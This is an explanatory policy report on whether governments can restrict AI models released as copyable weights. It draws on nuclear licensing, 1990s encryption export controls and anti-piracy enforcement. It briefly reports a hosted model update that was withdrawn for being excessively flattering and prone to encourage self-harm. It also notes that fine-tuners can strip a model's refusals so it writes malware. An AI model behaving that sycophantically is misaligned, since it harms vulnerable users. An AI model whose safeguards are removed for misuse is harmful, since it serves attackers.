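# Can Restrictions Driven by Public Alarm Bind AI Distributed as Software and Model Weights?

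## Why are copyable files harder to restrict than factories?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as the ones behind chatbots and coding assistants, are computer files. A company may spend months and a great deal of money producing one, but anyone who has the finished file can copy it as they would a film and run it on any suitable hardware. Governments have had most of their success restricting dangerous technology that stays in one place, such as power stations and chemical plants. This report is about what a government can still restrict when the technology is a file and public alarm prompts it to act.

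In June 2026, a US government order took offline Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by the American company Anthropic. The government had someone to give the order to because the models ran on servers that identifiable companies controlled. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the file of its model Kimi K3 on the internet for anyone to download. It is much less obvious who would receive an order about Kimi K3.

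### What a regulator can do to a reactor

A nuclear reactor is close to ideal for regulation because it cannot move, it burns a fuel that few organisations can make, and a known company runs it under a licence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Revocation, suspension, modification of licenses, permits, and approvals for cause* allows it to revoke, suspend or modify that licence over a false statement in the application or any condition that would have justified refusing it originally. The NRC can also take the fuel. After it revokes or suspends a licence, its *Subpart I--Modification and Revocation of Licenses* allows it to retake the licensee's "special nuclear material" (essentially plutonium and enriched uranium) immediately, and in cases of extreme importance to defence or public safety, it may do so before following any of the usual procedures.

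Regulators do use these powers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* recounts how the NRC ordered both operating reactors at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, to shut down on 31 March 1987 after allegations that control-room operators were routinely sleeping on the job. The NRC already knew where the reactors were. It did not permit a restart until April 1989, after the operator, Philadelphia Electric, had described radical changes. Even then, the company faced months of technical checks supervised by inspectors before it could reach full power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC could risk acting on a tip in part because it could undo the shutdown later.

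A pesticide plant has the same features in a weaker form. Its ingredients are more ordinary than uranium, but they arrive in bulk at a fixed address, and the company on the permit has assets that a court can seize. A government that has decided to act therefore knows where to go. These features don't guarantee safety, however. The plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984, also had an address and a known owner.

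Restrictions have relied mostly on controlling physical things, even where the real danger lay in knowledge. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared four technologies for the research organisation RAND and concluded that nonphysical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones. Leaks of nuclear secrets could not be reversed, and states could rediscover the science themselves, so non-proliferation efforts concentrated on fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. Dozens of states have been able to build or acquire nuclear weapons, and by Vermeer's count ten have done so.

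### What is in the file

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a *weight*, and *training* is the computation that sets the weights. Roughly, a computer trains a language model by giving it a passage of text, comparing its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusting the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first and most computationally intensive phase of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds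 of millions of dollars.

*Inference* happens after training, when someone gives the finished model a question or task and it computes a response. *Fine-tuning* is a further, far cheaper round of training that changes a finished model's behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model on X-ray images, and a criminal might fine-tune the same model so that it no longer refuses to write malware. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. They need the stronger model's answers but not its weights.

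A *hosted* model stays on the servers of its provider or a cloud company, and people use it over the internet. An *open-weight* model has weights that anyone may download, change and run. People often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong, since most developers who publish weights keep their training data and code private. The difference between open-weight and open-source models matters less for enforcement than it might seem. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that access to the weights is the key to repurposing a model.

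### What a published file lacks

Published weights have no single site to inspect. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the best-known *model hub* (a website from which people download weights). Each download may not represent a distinct user, but even a small fraction of that number would be more premises than any inspectorate could visit.

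Copying also uses up no scarce input. The *International Atomic Energy Agency* keeps track of nuclear material partly by accountancy, following declared quantities from facility to facility, alongside inspections, surveillance and satellite imagery, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes. That bookkeeping works because plutonium that turns up in one place has gone missing from another. A copied file leaves the original where it was, and nobody's inventory comes up short. (The sheer size of the largest models, which can reach terabytes, may make an unauthorised transfer somewhat easier to notice while the file is still inside a company.)

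No register lists the people who run a downloaded model, and the developer cannot see who they are. Developers attach licence terms to open weights, but such a licence is a private contract with strangers. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. Özcan and colleagues cite this case as an example of how hard such terms are to enforce.

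Hosted models and downloadable models differ most in how easily they can be withdrawn. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluation found the update excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. Casper and colleagues observe that OpenAI could stop distributing gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model, but had no reliable way to stop existing copies from circulating.

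AI also lacks the distinction nuclear regulators rely on between peaceful and dangerous versions of a technology. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that AI can't be separated this way, because the same system that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. An inspector who found the model file on a computer would learn very little about how its owner was using it.

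Differences like these have led many critics to reject nuclear comparisons for AI altogether. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the comparison and defends it, arguing that the differences can also be instructive. That seems right here, because the comparison fits some stages of AI better than others. It holds up fairly well before a model exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that advanced chips, like uranium, are hard to produce and can be regulated. It uses a photograph of a 960-megawatt Amazon data-centre campus beside the nuclear plant that powers it to show that both are easy to detect. A hosted model is still relatively easy to detect and regulate, since a known company runs it on known machines, but the comparison breaks down once the weights are released or leaked.

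### The stages of a model's life

Where an order can land therefore depends on how far along a model is. Seven stages cover most cases.

| Stage | What happens | Who could receive a legal order |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Firms design, make and sell the processors | Chip designers, manufacturers, exporters, large buyers |
| Training | A developer runs the computation that produces the weights | The developer; the cloud company that rents it machines |
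| Custody | The developer stores the weights and controls who can reach them | The developer; its cloud company |
| Release | The developer offers access to the model or publishes its weights | The developer, beforehand; model hubs, afterwards |
| Hosting | Someone runs the model on servers and serves answers | The developer, cloud companies, other hosting firms |
| Deployment | A business or public body builds the model into a product or service | The deployer |
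| Use | A person puts the model to some purpose | The user, if anyone can identify them |

Few actors control the stages at the top of the table. Only a few countries make the most powerful AI chips, and Klyman and Piliero name the computing power these chips provide, or *compute*, as one aspect of AI that governments can control. A stage like this is a *chokepoint* because most users must pass through it and few actors control it.

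An order to one company can cover every copy of a model's weights only while that company has sole custody of them. Sole custody can end because the company shares the weights or because someone steals them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but it cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

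A developer can publish the weights of a hosted model at any time, but nobody can reverse the release, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models' weights, helped write the framework, so the point does not come from a competitor with closed models. This irreversibility explains why so many proposals focus on release. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, listed the main ones in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*: bans on wide distribution, export controls (rules that require a government licence to send something abroad), licences for firms that receive weights, limits on online access, and staged release to gradually larger groups. The agency also raised the objection that if other countries able to build such models do not restrict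 them, the risks will persist whatever the United States does.

More parties become involved once a model is released. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) separates the developer from the deployer, the end user and the fine-tuner, because any of them may be the one evading the rules. For a hosted model, a cloud company can act as an intermediary between these parties and the regulator, keeping records and cutting off customers. A downloaded model may have no such intermediary, although the largest ones still need substantial hardware to run. Fine-tuners complicate enforcement further because they can download a model, strip out its safeguards and release it again under a new name, possibly in another country. The original developer may never hear of it.

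### Four things "binding" can mean

Arguments about whether AI can be restricted often go wrong because the two sides have different goals in mind. A restriction might bind in four senses.

1. It prevents creation: nobody trains the model. This depends on the chip and training stages.
2. It prevents spread: the model exists, but the weights stay with the people authorised to hold them. One leak or one publication can defeat it.
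3. It reduces use: copies exist, but fewer people run them, or they run them for fewer purposes, because the law has made doing so harder, costlier or riskier. Success here is a matter of degree.
4. It punishes misuse: the law leaves the file alone and penalises whoever does harm with it. The authorities need a culprit they can identify and reach, and they usually act after the damage.

An order that makes a model hub remove a model does not prevent the model's creation or punish anyone who has misused it, and it does little to limit the model's spread if people have already stored copies or posted them elsewhere. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* assesses removal as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, so the order may still do reasonably well at limiting misuse. The survival of copies shows only that the order failed to stop the model from spreading. Conversely,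 convicting a fraudster who used an AI model does not show that a government can contain the model.

### Alarm, and whose alarm it is

An *alarm-driven* restriction is one that a government adopts quickly after an event or warning frightens the public or officials. The shutdown order after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is a clear example. On 28 March 1979, about half the core of the plant's Unit 2 reactor melted. For a time people feared widespread contamination, but the crisis ended without a major release of dangerous radiation, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In June, the state's governor wrote to the NRC opposing any restart of Unit 1, the site's other reactor, until the commission had resolved several serious issues. On 2 July, the NRC ordered Unit 1 to stay shut indefinitely. Broader changes to operator training and emergency planning followed.

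At Three Mile Island, the order came months after the public alarm and still worked because Unit 1 could not be copied or moved. Timing matters much more for a model. If the alarming discovery comes while the weights are still in the developer's custody, a government has roughly the options it had in Pennsylvania. If it comes a week after publication, an order can no longer bind that model in the first sense and can barely bind it in the second. A regulator that waits for solid evidence, which is normally good practice, may therefore miss the period when an order would have been most effective.

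The public and officials do not always fear the same things. Vermeer traces public fear of nuclear technology to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, images of later weapons tests, and accidents such as Chernobyl, and doubts that AI will ever produce anything similar. Such fear gives politicians a reason to act openly, though it may focus on whatever is most visible. Officials can also fear a danger that most people have never heard of, perhaps because of secret information, and then they have to persuade companies and researchers who do not share their worry. US security agencies faced this problem with encryption. They had some early success in limiting it while academics and industry accepted that national security was at stake, but lost ground as that agreement weakened.

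## Did export controls keep strong encryption from spreading?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. The scrambling method, called a *cipher*, is mathematical, and once a programmer has turned it into software, anyone who has the software can copy it as easily as any other file. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the FBI, which taps telephones, both stood to lose much of their ability to understand what they intercepted if that software became common.

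The US government restricted the spread of strong encryption mainly through export law. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption as a weapon, on the same Munitions List as missiles and tanks, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. The list covered products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home. Under the rules of the late 1990s, the special encryption controls applied to software that kept messages confidential but not to software that checked a user's identity, according to Dorothy Denning's *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls*.

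### How the limit on key length worked

A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion. An eavesdropper with no faster method can try them one after another until the message turns into readable text. This *brute-force* search succeeds, on average, about halfway through. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so a 50-bit key takes about a thousand times as long to find as a 40-bit key, and a 128-bit key takes 2⁸⁸ times as long, or roughly 3 × 10²⁶.

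The table assumes a machine that tests a billion keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²² years |

Faster hardware helps an eavesdropper only against the shorter keys at the top of the table. A machine a million times faster would search the 56-bit keys in just over a minute but would still need about 10¹⁶ years for the 128-bit keys, hundreds of thousands of times the age of the universe.

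The 40-bit limit let American companies sell foreigners encryption that would prevent casual snooping but not stop the NSA. By the mid-1990s, people without an intelligence agency's resources could break it too. In August 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations and a few larger machines. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a longer, 56-bit key in 56 hours.

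The export edition of Lotus Notes, an office e-mail program, was a compromise. From 1996 it used 64-bit keys but attached 24 of the bits to each message in a form that only the NSA could read. The NSA therefore had to search for only the remaining 40 bits, while everyone else had to search for all 64.

### PGP leaves the country

In 1991 a US Senate bill included a clause urging makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could obtain the plain text of messages. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, feared that a ban on private encryption would follow, so he released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") early, in June of that year. PGP was a free program for encrypting e-mail and files. Other people posted it on computer networks, and it soon spread abroad.

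The first version of PGP used a cipher that Zimmermann had designed himself, which proved weak. Version 2.0, which programmers in Europe and New Zealand helped to write, replaced it in 1992 with IDEA, a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key. PGP therefore already relied on a foreign cipher when US investigators began to treat it as an American munition.

The US Customs Service began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 on suspicion of exporting munitions without a licence, and a federal grand jury in San Jose heard evidence. It was not clear that he had exported anything, since he had given his program away inside the United States and strangers had taken it abroad. Prosecutors closed the case without charges in January 1996. Zimmermann had spent three years under threat of prison, which may well have discouraged other programmers, but the investigation did not remove the copies already abroad.

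Meanwhile, Zimmermann's supporters had found a loophole in the rules. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's complete source code (the human-readable text of the program) as a printed book. Books had long had more protection than software, and when the Commerce Department wrote new encryption rules in late 1996, it expressly exempted printed source code but still controlled the same text on a disk. In 1997 Zimmermann's company used this exemption to ship the printed source code of PGP 5.0 to Europe, where volunteers scanned thousands of pages, corrected the scanning errors and turned the text back into a working program. Around the same time, a mathematician was challenging the controls as a restraint on speech in *Bernstein v. United States*.

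### A chip with a spare key

In April 1993 the White House tried another approach, called *key escrow*. If strong encryption was going to spread anyway, the government would supply it and keep a copy of every key. The device was the Clipper chip, meant mainly for telephones, and it used an 80-bit cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret.

1. Each chip left the factory with a serial number and its own secret key. Officials split that key into two parts, each useless alone, and two government agencies stored one part each.
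2. When two people began a call, their telephones agreed on a fresh *session key* to encrypt the conversation.
3. The sender's chip encrypted the session key with the chip's own secret key, then added its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors or tampering. It encrypted this bundle with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips and sent it along with the call.
4. The receiver's chip tested the checksum and refused to decrypt the call if it was wrong.
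5. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could open the bundle with the family key and read the serial number. They then obtained the two parts of the chip's key from the agencies, combined them, recovered the session key and listened.

The fourth step was meant to stop users from sending junk in place of the bundle. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that the test was too weak. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so on average one random bundle in 65,536 passes. A user could try random bundles on their own chip until one passed and then send that one. On the prototype card that Blaze tested, the search took about 42 minutes on average, which was too slow for a telephone call but tolerable for e-mail or stored files. The receiver's unmodified chip would accept the fake, so the user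 could have the NSA's cipher without the escrow, and police who opened the bundle would find nothing they could use.

A longer checksum would have prevented this attack, so Blaze's paper probably doesn't explain Clipper's failure alone. Weak demand was the larger problem. Clipper was voluntary, and a criminal who knew about the spare key had no reason to choose it. Foreign customers had little reason to buy telephones whose keys were held by two US agencies. Cryptographers disliked having to trust a cipher they could not examine. In a 1994 poll for Time and CNN, 80 per cent of respondents opposed the chip after hearing what it did. The government had hoped that its own purchases would make Clipper the standard, but hardly anyone else bought it.

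The idea of a spare key survived for a few years in the export rules. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. According to the Federalist Society's account, Commerce let a manufacturer export software with keys of up to 56 bits and no spare key if it submitted a plan to build and sell products that had one.

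### Counting the foreign products

Industry's main complaint was that the controls gave the market to foreign companies without denying anybody encryption. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) tried to measure this in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. They updated an earlier survey, which had found 656 foreign products by December 1997, by posting a call for information to specialist newsgroups and mailing lists, going through trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searching the web. Their new total was 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, an increase of 22 per cent in about a year and a half. They also judged that the foreign products were on average as good as American ones, partly from samples that one of the participating laboratories had bought or downloaded over the years.

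Hoffman and colleagues could identify only 167 of the 805 products, about a fifth, as using ciphers stronger than the 56-bit standard of the time, though they describe this as a minimum. They also had reasons to look hard for products. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group campaigning against the controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the researchers worked for Network Associates, which by then owned PGP. Still, the survey names the products and their makers, which is good evidence that they existed.

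Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), when governments were again discussing compulsory access to encrypted data. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, asked readers of his blog and newsletter for suggestions and received about 600 entries. The team found more in app stores, on Wikipedia lists and on the code-sharing site GitHub. They counted 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Of the foreign products, 44 per cent were free and 34 per cent were open source. The researchers assessed quality mostly from marketing material, which is weak evidence of how secure a product is.

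Their most useful finding about copyable files is that development can continue after the original developer gives up. The anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a free program for encrypting disks, abandoned it in 2014. Because the source code was public, other people continued it in at least three separate versions, based in France, Germany and Tanzania. Ordering the original developers to stop would have achieved no more than their own decision to do so.

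Schneier and colleagues write that the 1999 survey showed that the controls did nothing to reduce encryption's availability around the world. A count of products cannot establish this, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the controls. A count also does not measure how many people use each product. The number of known foreign products fell from 805 to 546 between the two surveys, while encryption went from a specialist purchase to a standard part of phones and web browsers.

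The administration announced looser rules in September 1999, soon after the first survey, and put them into force on 14 January 2000. At the time, bills to relax the controls were moving through Congress, American companies were losing sales, and the court challenge was unresolved. The new rules let companies export strong encryption to most customers and let programmers post open-source encryption online if they notified the government. The US government's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists controls that remained, including a review of products before sale, reports after export, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments and military organisations.

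### What the controls may have delayed

The controls could still be useful to the government. PGP reached people who were worried enough to install it and patient enough to learn it. Most people use whatever encryption is already in their software, and in the 1990s American companies made most of that software. A company that wanted to sell worldwide had to give everyone weak encryption, maintain two versions, or leave encryption out. Denning, who had publicly defended Clipper, observes in *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* that manufacturers wanted to build cheaply and sell as widely as possible, and both aims were reasons not to make a strong domestic edition.

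Both sides of the dispute largely agreed that export controls hindered encryption. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues quote, found that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving security in general-purpose software. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) called export controls the most powerful obstacle to the development of encryption. The campaign wanted the controls gone, so it had some incentive to stress the harm.

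Export controls kept strong encryption out of the browsers that Netscape and Microsoft could sell to German banks. Brokat, a company founded in Stuttgart in 1994, supplied the encryption instead, and by 1998 it had half the European internet-banking market, according to an advisory committee report that Hoffman and colleagues reproduce. Baltimore Technologies sold a program that rerouted the traffic of 40-bit browsers through its own 128-bit encryption. A bank with money and a clear need could buy such products, but a private person with an export browser usually didn't know that its encryption was weak.

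It is harder to say how long the delay lasted, because the controls were not the only obstacle. Computers were slow, encryption made websites more expensive to run, and many site owners saw no need for it. By Mozilla's measurements, only about 40 per cent of the pages Firefox users loaded at the end of 2015 came over an encrypted connection. That was almost sixteen years after the rules loosened, so the controls can't be responsible for all of the delay. They probably did hold back encryption in mass-market products during the 1990s, which would have been useful to an agency that collects traffic in bulk. In the terms of the previous section, the controls reduced use for a time but did not prevent spread.

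### The weak ciphers that stayed behind

This partial success caused security problems later. In the 1990s, engineers built weak options for export customers into the protocol that protects web connections, now called TLS. When a browser connects to a server, the two first use public-key mathematics to agree on a session key. The export rules capped the numbers in this step at 512 bits. (This length isn't comparable to those in the table, because an attacker can exploit the structure of the numbers instead of trying every key.) After 2000 nobody needed the export options, but many servers and programs kept them.

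In March 2015, researchers at Microsoft and INRIA, the French computer-science institute, published an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit key, and a bug made many browsers accept it although they had never asked for it. The attacker could then factor the key, splitting a large number into the two primes that produce it, in under eight hours on about $100 worth of rented computers. Servers often reused the same key for a long time, so factoring one key could expose many connections. Scans by a University of Michigan team found that 36.7 per cent of web servers with browser-trusted certificates, including the server for the NSA's website, still offered the export option when the attack became public.

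Logjam followed in May, described by David Adrian, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). It exploited a flaw in the protocol itself when connections used Diffie–Hellman, a different method of agreeing on keys, so even browsers without FREAK's bug could be attacked. The team found that 8.4 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular supported export-grade Diffie–Hellman, and that most of the vulnerable servers shared a single 512-bit prime number. After a week of computation on that prime, they could break an individual connection in about a minute.

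These figures measure how many sites were open to attack, not how many attacks took place, and browser makers closed both holes quickly. But they are evidence against the controls that the product surveys could not provide. The government had weakened encryption for foreigners, and the weakness still put Americans at risk fifteen years after it relaxed the controls. It could not recall the weak versions, for the same reason it could not recall PGP.

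### Britain's order to Apple

Governments have since had more success with the companies that store people's data. In January 2025 the British government served Apple with a secret *technical capability notice*, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that can require a company to change its service so that the authorities can get at data. The notice targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage. When the setting is on, only the user's own devices hold the encryption keys, so Apple cannot read the data even under a court order. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the first notice covered users worldwide and required Apple to remove the protection where "reasonably practicable".

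The Washington Post revealed the notice in February 2025. Later that month Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain but kept it elsewhere. New British users could no longer choose end-to-end encryption for ten kinds of data, including device backups, photos and notes. iMessage, health records and saved passwords remained end-to-end encrypted. Apple said it could not turn the setting off for people who already used it, so it would give them a period to do so themselves if they wanted to keep their iCloud accounts. Apple had no access to these users' keys, so its leverage came from its control over their accounts.

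Britain dropped the worldwide version of its demand after months of American pressure. President Trump had compared the demand to something one hears about with China. Privacy International, a campaign group that is suing over the notices, records in its timeline *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* that by October 2025 the Financial Times had reported a second notice, limited to "British users". The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears surveillance cases, then dismissed Apple's first challenge because circumstances had changed. Apple filed a new complaint in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*.

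The government refused throughout to confirm that any notice existed, but on 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received one. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges found officials had themselves briefed newspapers about the order. The notice's contents remain secret. The tribunal has yet to decide whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple argues, among other things, that the government cannot use this power to regulate the security that a company offers its customers.

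For now, the government seems to have got much of what it wanted from the order. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have complied in effect by withdrawing the setting. Whether this helps the police catch serious criminals depends on how many switch to something else. Schneier and colleagues expected clever criminals to switch easily and careless ones to get caught anyway. Technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply change services once they knew a means of access existed. The officials may be right about most people, since few users ever change a default. But a British user who wants the old protection can still encrypt a folder with VeraCrypt, the French successor to TrueCrypt, and store it on iCloud, leaving Apple only the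 encrypted copy to hand over.

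## Did lawsuits, site closures and blocking reduce file sharing?

For most of the 1990s encryption was used mainly by specialists, so the export controls never had to restrain large numbers of people. Copyright law did have to, because from 1999 tens of millions of people began copying songs, and later films, over the internet without paying. The companies that owned the recordings went to court against nearly everyone involved, from the listeners to the firms that sold them their internet connections. Economists have measured the effects of several of these campaigns, so file sharing is better evidence than encryption on whether the law can reduce the use of files that cannot be recalled.

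### From one index to none

Napster, which a student named Shawn Fanning released in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's hard disks. Each user's program sent Napster's servers a list of the songs on that user's disk, and the servers merged the lists into one index. Someone looking for a song searched the index, got the address of a user who had it, and copied the file directly from that user's computer.

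The index made Napster easy to use and easy to shut down. Record companies sued in December 1999, and in February 2001 a federal appeals court held that Napster was probably liable because it knew about the copying and could block it. When the trial judge insisted on a filter that let no infringing songs through, Napster switched off file sharing in July. The songs were still on millions of users' disks, but people could no longer find them through Napster.

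Gnutella (2000) had no central index. A user's program sent each search to its neighbours, which passed it to theirs, usually for up to seven steps. If every computer had four neighbours, a search could reach up to 4,372 computers in seven steps. Gnutella's programmers worked for a subsidiary of AOL, which withdrew the program within about a day. By then people had downloaded it, and other programmers soon worked out how to write compatible versions.

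The relayed searches clogged the network. Kazaa (2001) reduced the traffic by putting small indexes on "supernodes", users' computers with fast connections. If one supernode disappeared, the programs that relied on it connected to another.

BitTorrent (2001) was designed to move very large files. It cuts a film into small pieces, and everyone downloading the film sends the pieces they already have to the others. A small "torrent" file contains a checksum for each piece and, in the original design, the address of a *tracker*, a server that lists who is sharing. BitTorrent has no search function, so people look for torrents on websites such as The Pirate Bay. The film studios therefore had a target for lawsuits again, but these websites were easy to replace. In 2012, after The Pirate Bay had switched from torrent files to short links, a user packed its whole index into a file of about 90 megabytes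 that anyone could copy.

### Suing the software makers

Grokster, a company that distributed a program built on Kazaa's technology, won in the lower courts because it could not see or stop what its users copied. It also had a strong precedent from 1984, when the Supreme Court let Sony sell the Betamax video recorder because the machine had substantial lawful uses, even though some buyers infringed copyright with it.

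The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Grokster in June 2005, but it did not outlaw the software. Ballotpedia's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* quotes the test, which applies to a business that "distributes a device with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". The judges found signs of that purpose in Grokster's conduct. It had courted former Napster users, had not tried to filter out infringing files, and made its money from advertising, so it earned more when people used the software more. The lack of a filter would not have been enough by itself. Programmers could still lawfully release the same code if they did not encourage infringement.

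Grokster closed that November. LimeWire, a popular Gnutella program, lasted until October 2010, when a federal judge ordered the company behind it to disable the file-sharing functions. The company had published the program's source code, and within weeks anonymous programmers released a "Pirate Edition". The ruling's main effect was probably to stop firms with investors and advertisers from building their business on infringement. Volunteers could carry on because they had no business to lose.

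### Suing and warning the users

The American record industry began suing individual listeners in September 2003 and sued tens of thousands before it gave up the campaign in 2008. Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2006) found that publicity around these cases reduced the amount of pirated music available, but much remained.

In April 2009 Sweden made such cases easier with a law that let copyright owners request the personal details of suspected infringers. Swedish internet traffic dropped noticeably within a day (TorrentFreak, 2014). In *Piracy and music sales*, Adermon and Liang (2014) compared changes in internet traffic and music sales in Sweden with those in Norway and Finland over the same period. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, isolates the law's effect if the three countries would otherwise have changed in the same way. Adermon and Liang found that the law cut internet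 traffic by 16 per cent and raised music sales by 36 per cent in its first six months. The effects almost disappeared after that, which they think was probably because the authorities hardly enforced the law.

The conviction of four men over The Pirate Bay by a Stockholm court in the same month may have caused some of the initial rise. Beard (2009) suggested in *Swedish music sales rise post-piracy* that both events might have contributed to that year's sales. The streaming service Spotify is a less likely explanation, because it opened in Norway and Finland at the same time as in Sweden, the previous autumn, and its effect is unlikely to have disappeared after six months.

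Under France's HADOPI law, an agency warned suspected infringers first by e-mail and then by registered letter. After a third offence within a year, it could refer the case to a judge, who could suspend the person's internet account for up to a month. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared the four largest record labels' weekly iTunes sales in France with those in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium. French sales were 22 to 25 per cent higher than they otherwise would have been, and stayed higher for the two years of the data.

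Sales pulled ahead in March 2009, while parliament was still publicly debating the bill. The law took effect that October, the first warnings went out in September 2010, and nobody had been penalised by May 2011, when the data end. If HADOPI caused the increase, people were at first responding to the news that a law was coming. Sales should also have risen most in the most pirated genres if the new customers were former pirates. The estimated rise was 30 per cent for rap and hip hop, which French listeners pirated most, and 7 per cent for genres such as classical and jazz, but these estimates were too imprecise to rule out an equal rise in every genre.

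It also makes the Swedish result harder to explain. Weak enforcement can't fully explain why the effect faded in Sweden, since France had not punished anyone either. France did have a public campaign and, eventually, letters sent to people's homes, which may have kept the threat credible. The two studies also measured different things. The French one covered only iTunes, when four-fifths of French music sales were still physical.

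Even on the favourable estimate, the gain was modest. The researchers put it at €13.8 million a year in iTunes revenue, against reported running costs of about €12 million for the agency. (The international record-industry body paid Danaher to present the findings to it.)

### Closing the sites

By 2012 much film piracy had moved to *cyberlockers*, websites that store users' files and provide download links. Megaupload was among the largest, with 25 petabytes of files. A cyberlocker is more vulnerable to being shut down than Napster was, because it stores the files themselves, as a model hub stores weights. On 19 January 2012 the US Justice Department seized Megaupload's servers, and within days all of its content was offline.

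Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, compared digital film sales across countries that had relied on Megaupload to different degrees before it closed. Nearly 17 per cent of Spanish internet users had visited it or its sister site in the month before the closure, compared with under 2 per cent of Americans. If the closure pushed people towards paying, sales should have grown most in places like Spain, and they did. They estimated that the closure raised three major studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent across 12 countries over 18 weeks. They saw no similar pattern at the same time the following year.

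That is a real gain for the studios, but it reflects only a small change in pirates' habits. The two sites had about 24 million visitors in those countries in December 2011, and closing them led to roughly 54,000 to 66,000 additional purchases and rentals a week, or about one a month for every hundred former visitors. This count leaves out other studios, DVDs and cinemas.

Germany's kino.to offered at least 1.3 million links to films and television episodes, but other companies' file-hosting services held nearly all of the files. Police closed the site without warning on 8 June 2011, when it had 79 per cent of the German market for unlicensed streaming. In *Catch Me if You Can*, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) tracked the web browsing of 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and Britain throughout 2011.

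Former kino.to users cut their visits to pirate sites by about 27 per cent on average, far less than the site's market share would suggest, and much of the drop had disappeared after five weeks. For Germany as a whole, the reduction was 4.5 per cent, and visits to legal video services, cinema websites and Amazon's DVD pages did not increase significantly. Two sites, one of them new, each took about a third of the market and 17 others shared the rest, so the next police operation would have had to target more than one site.

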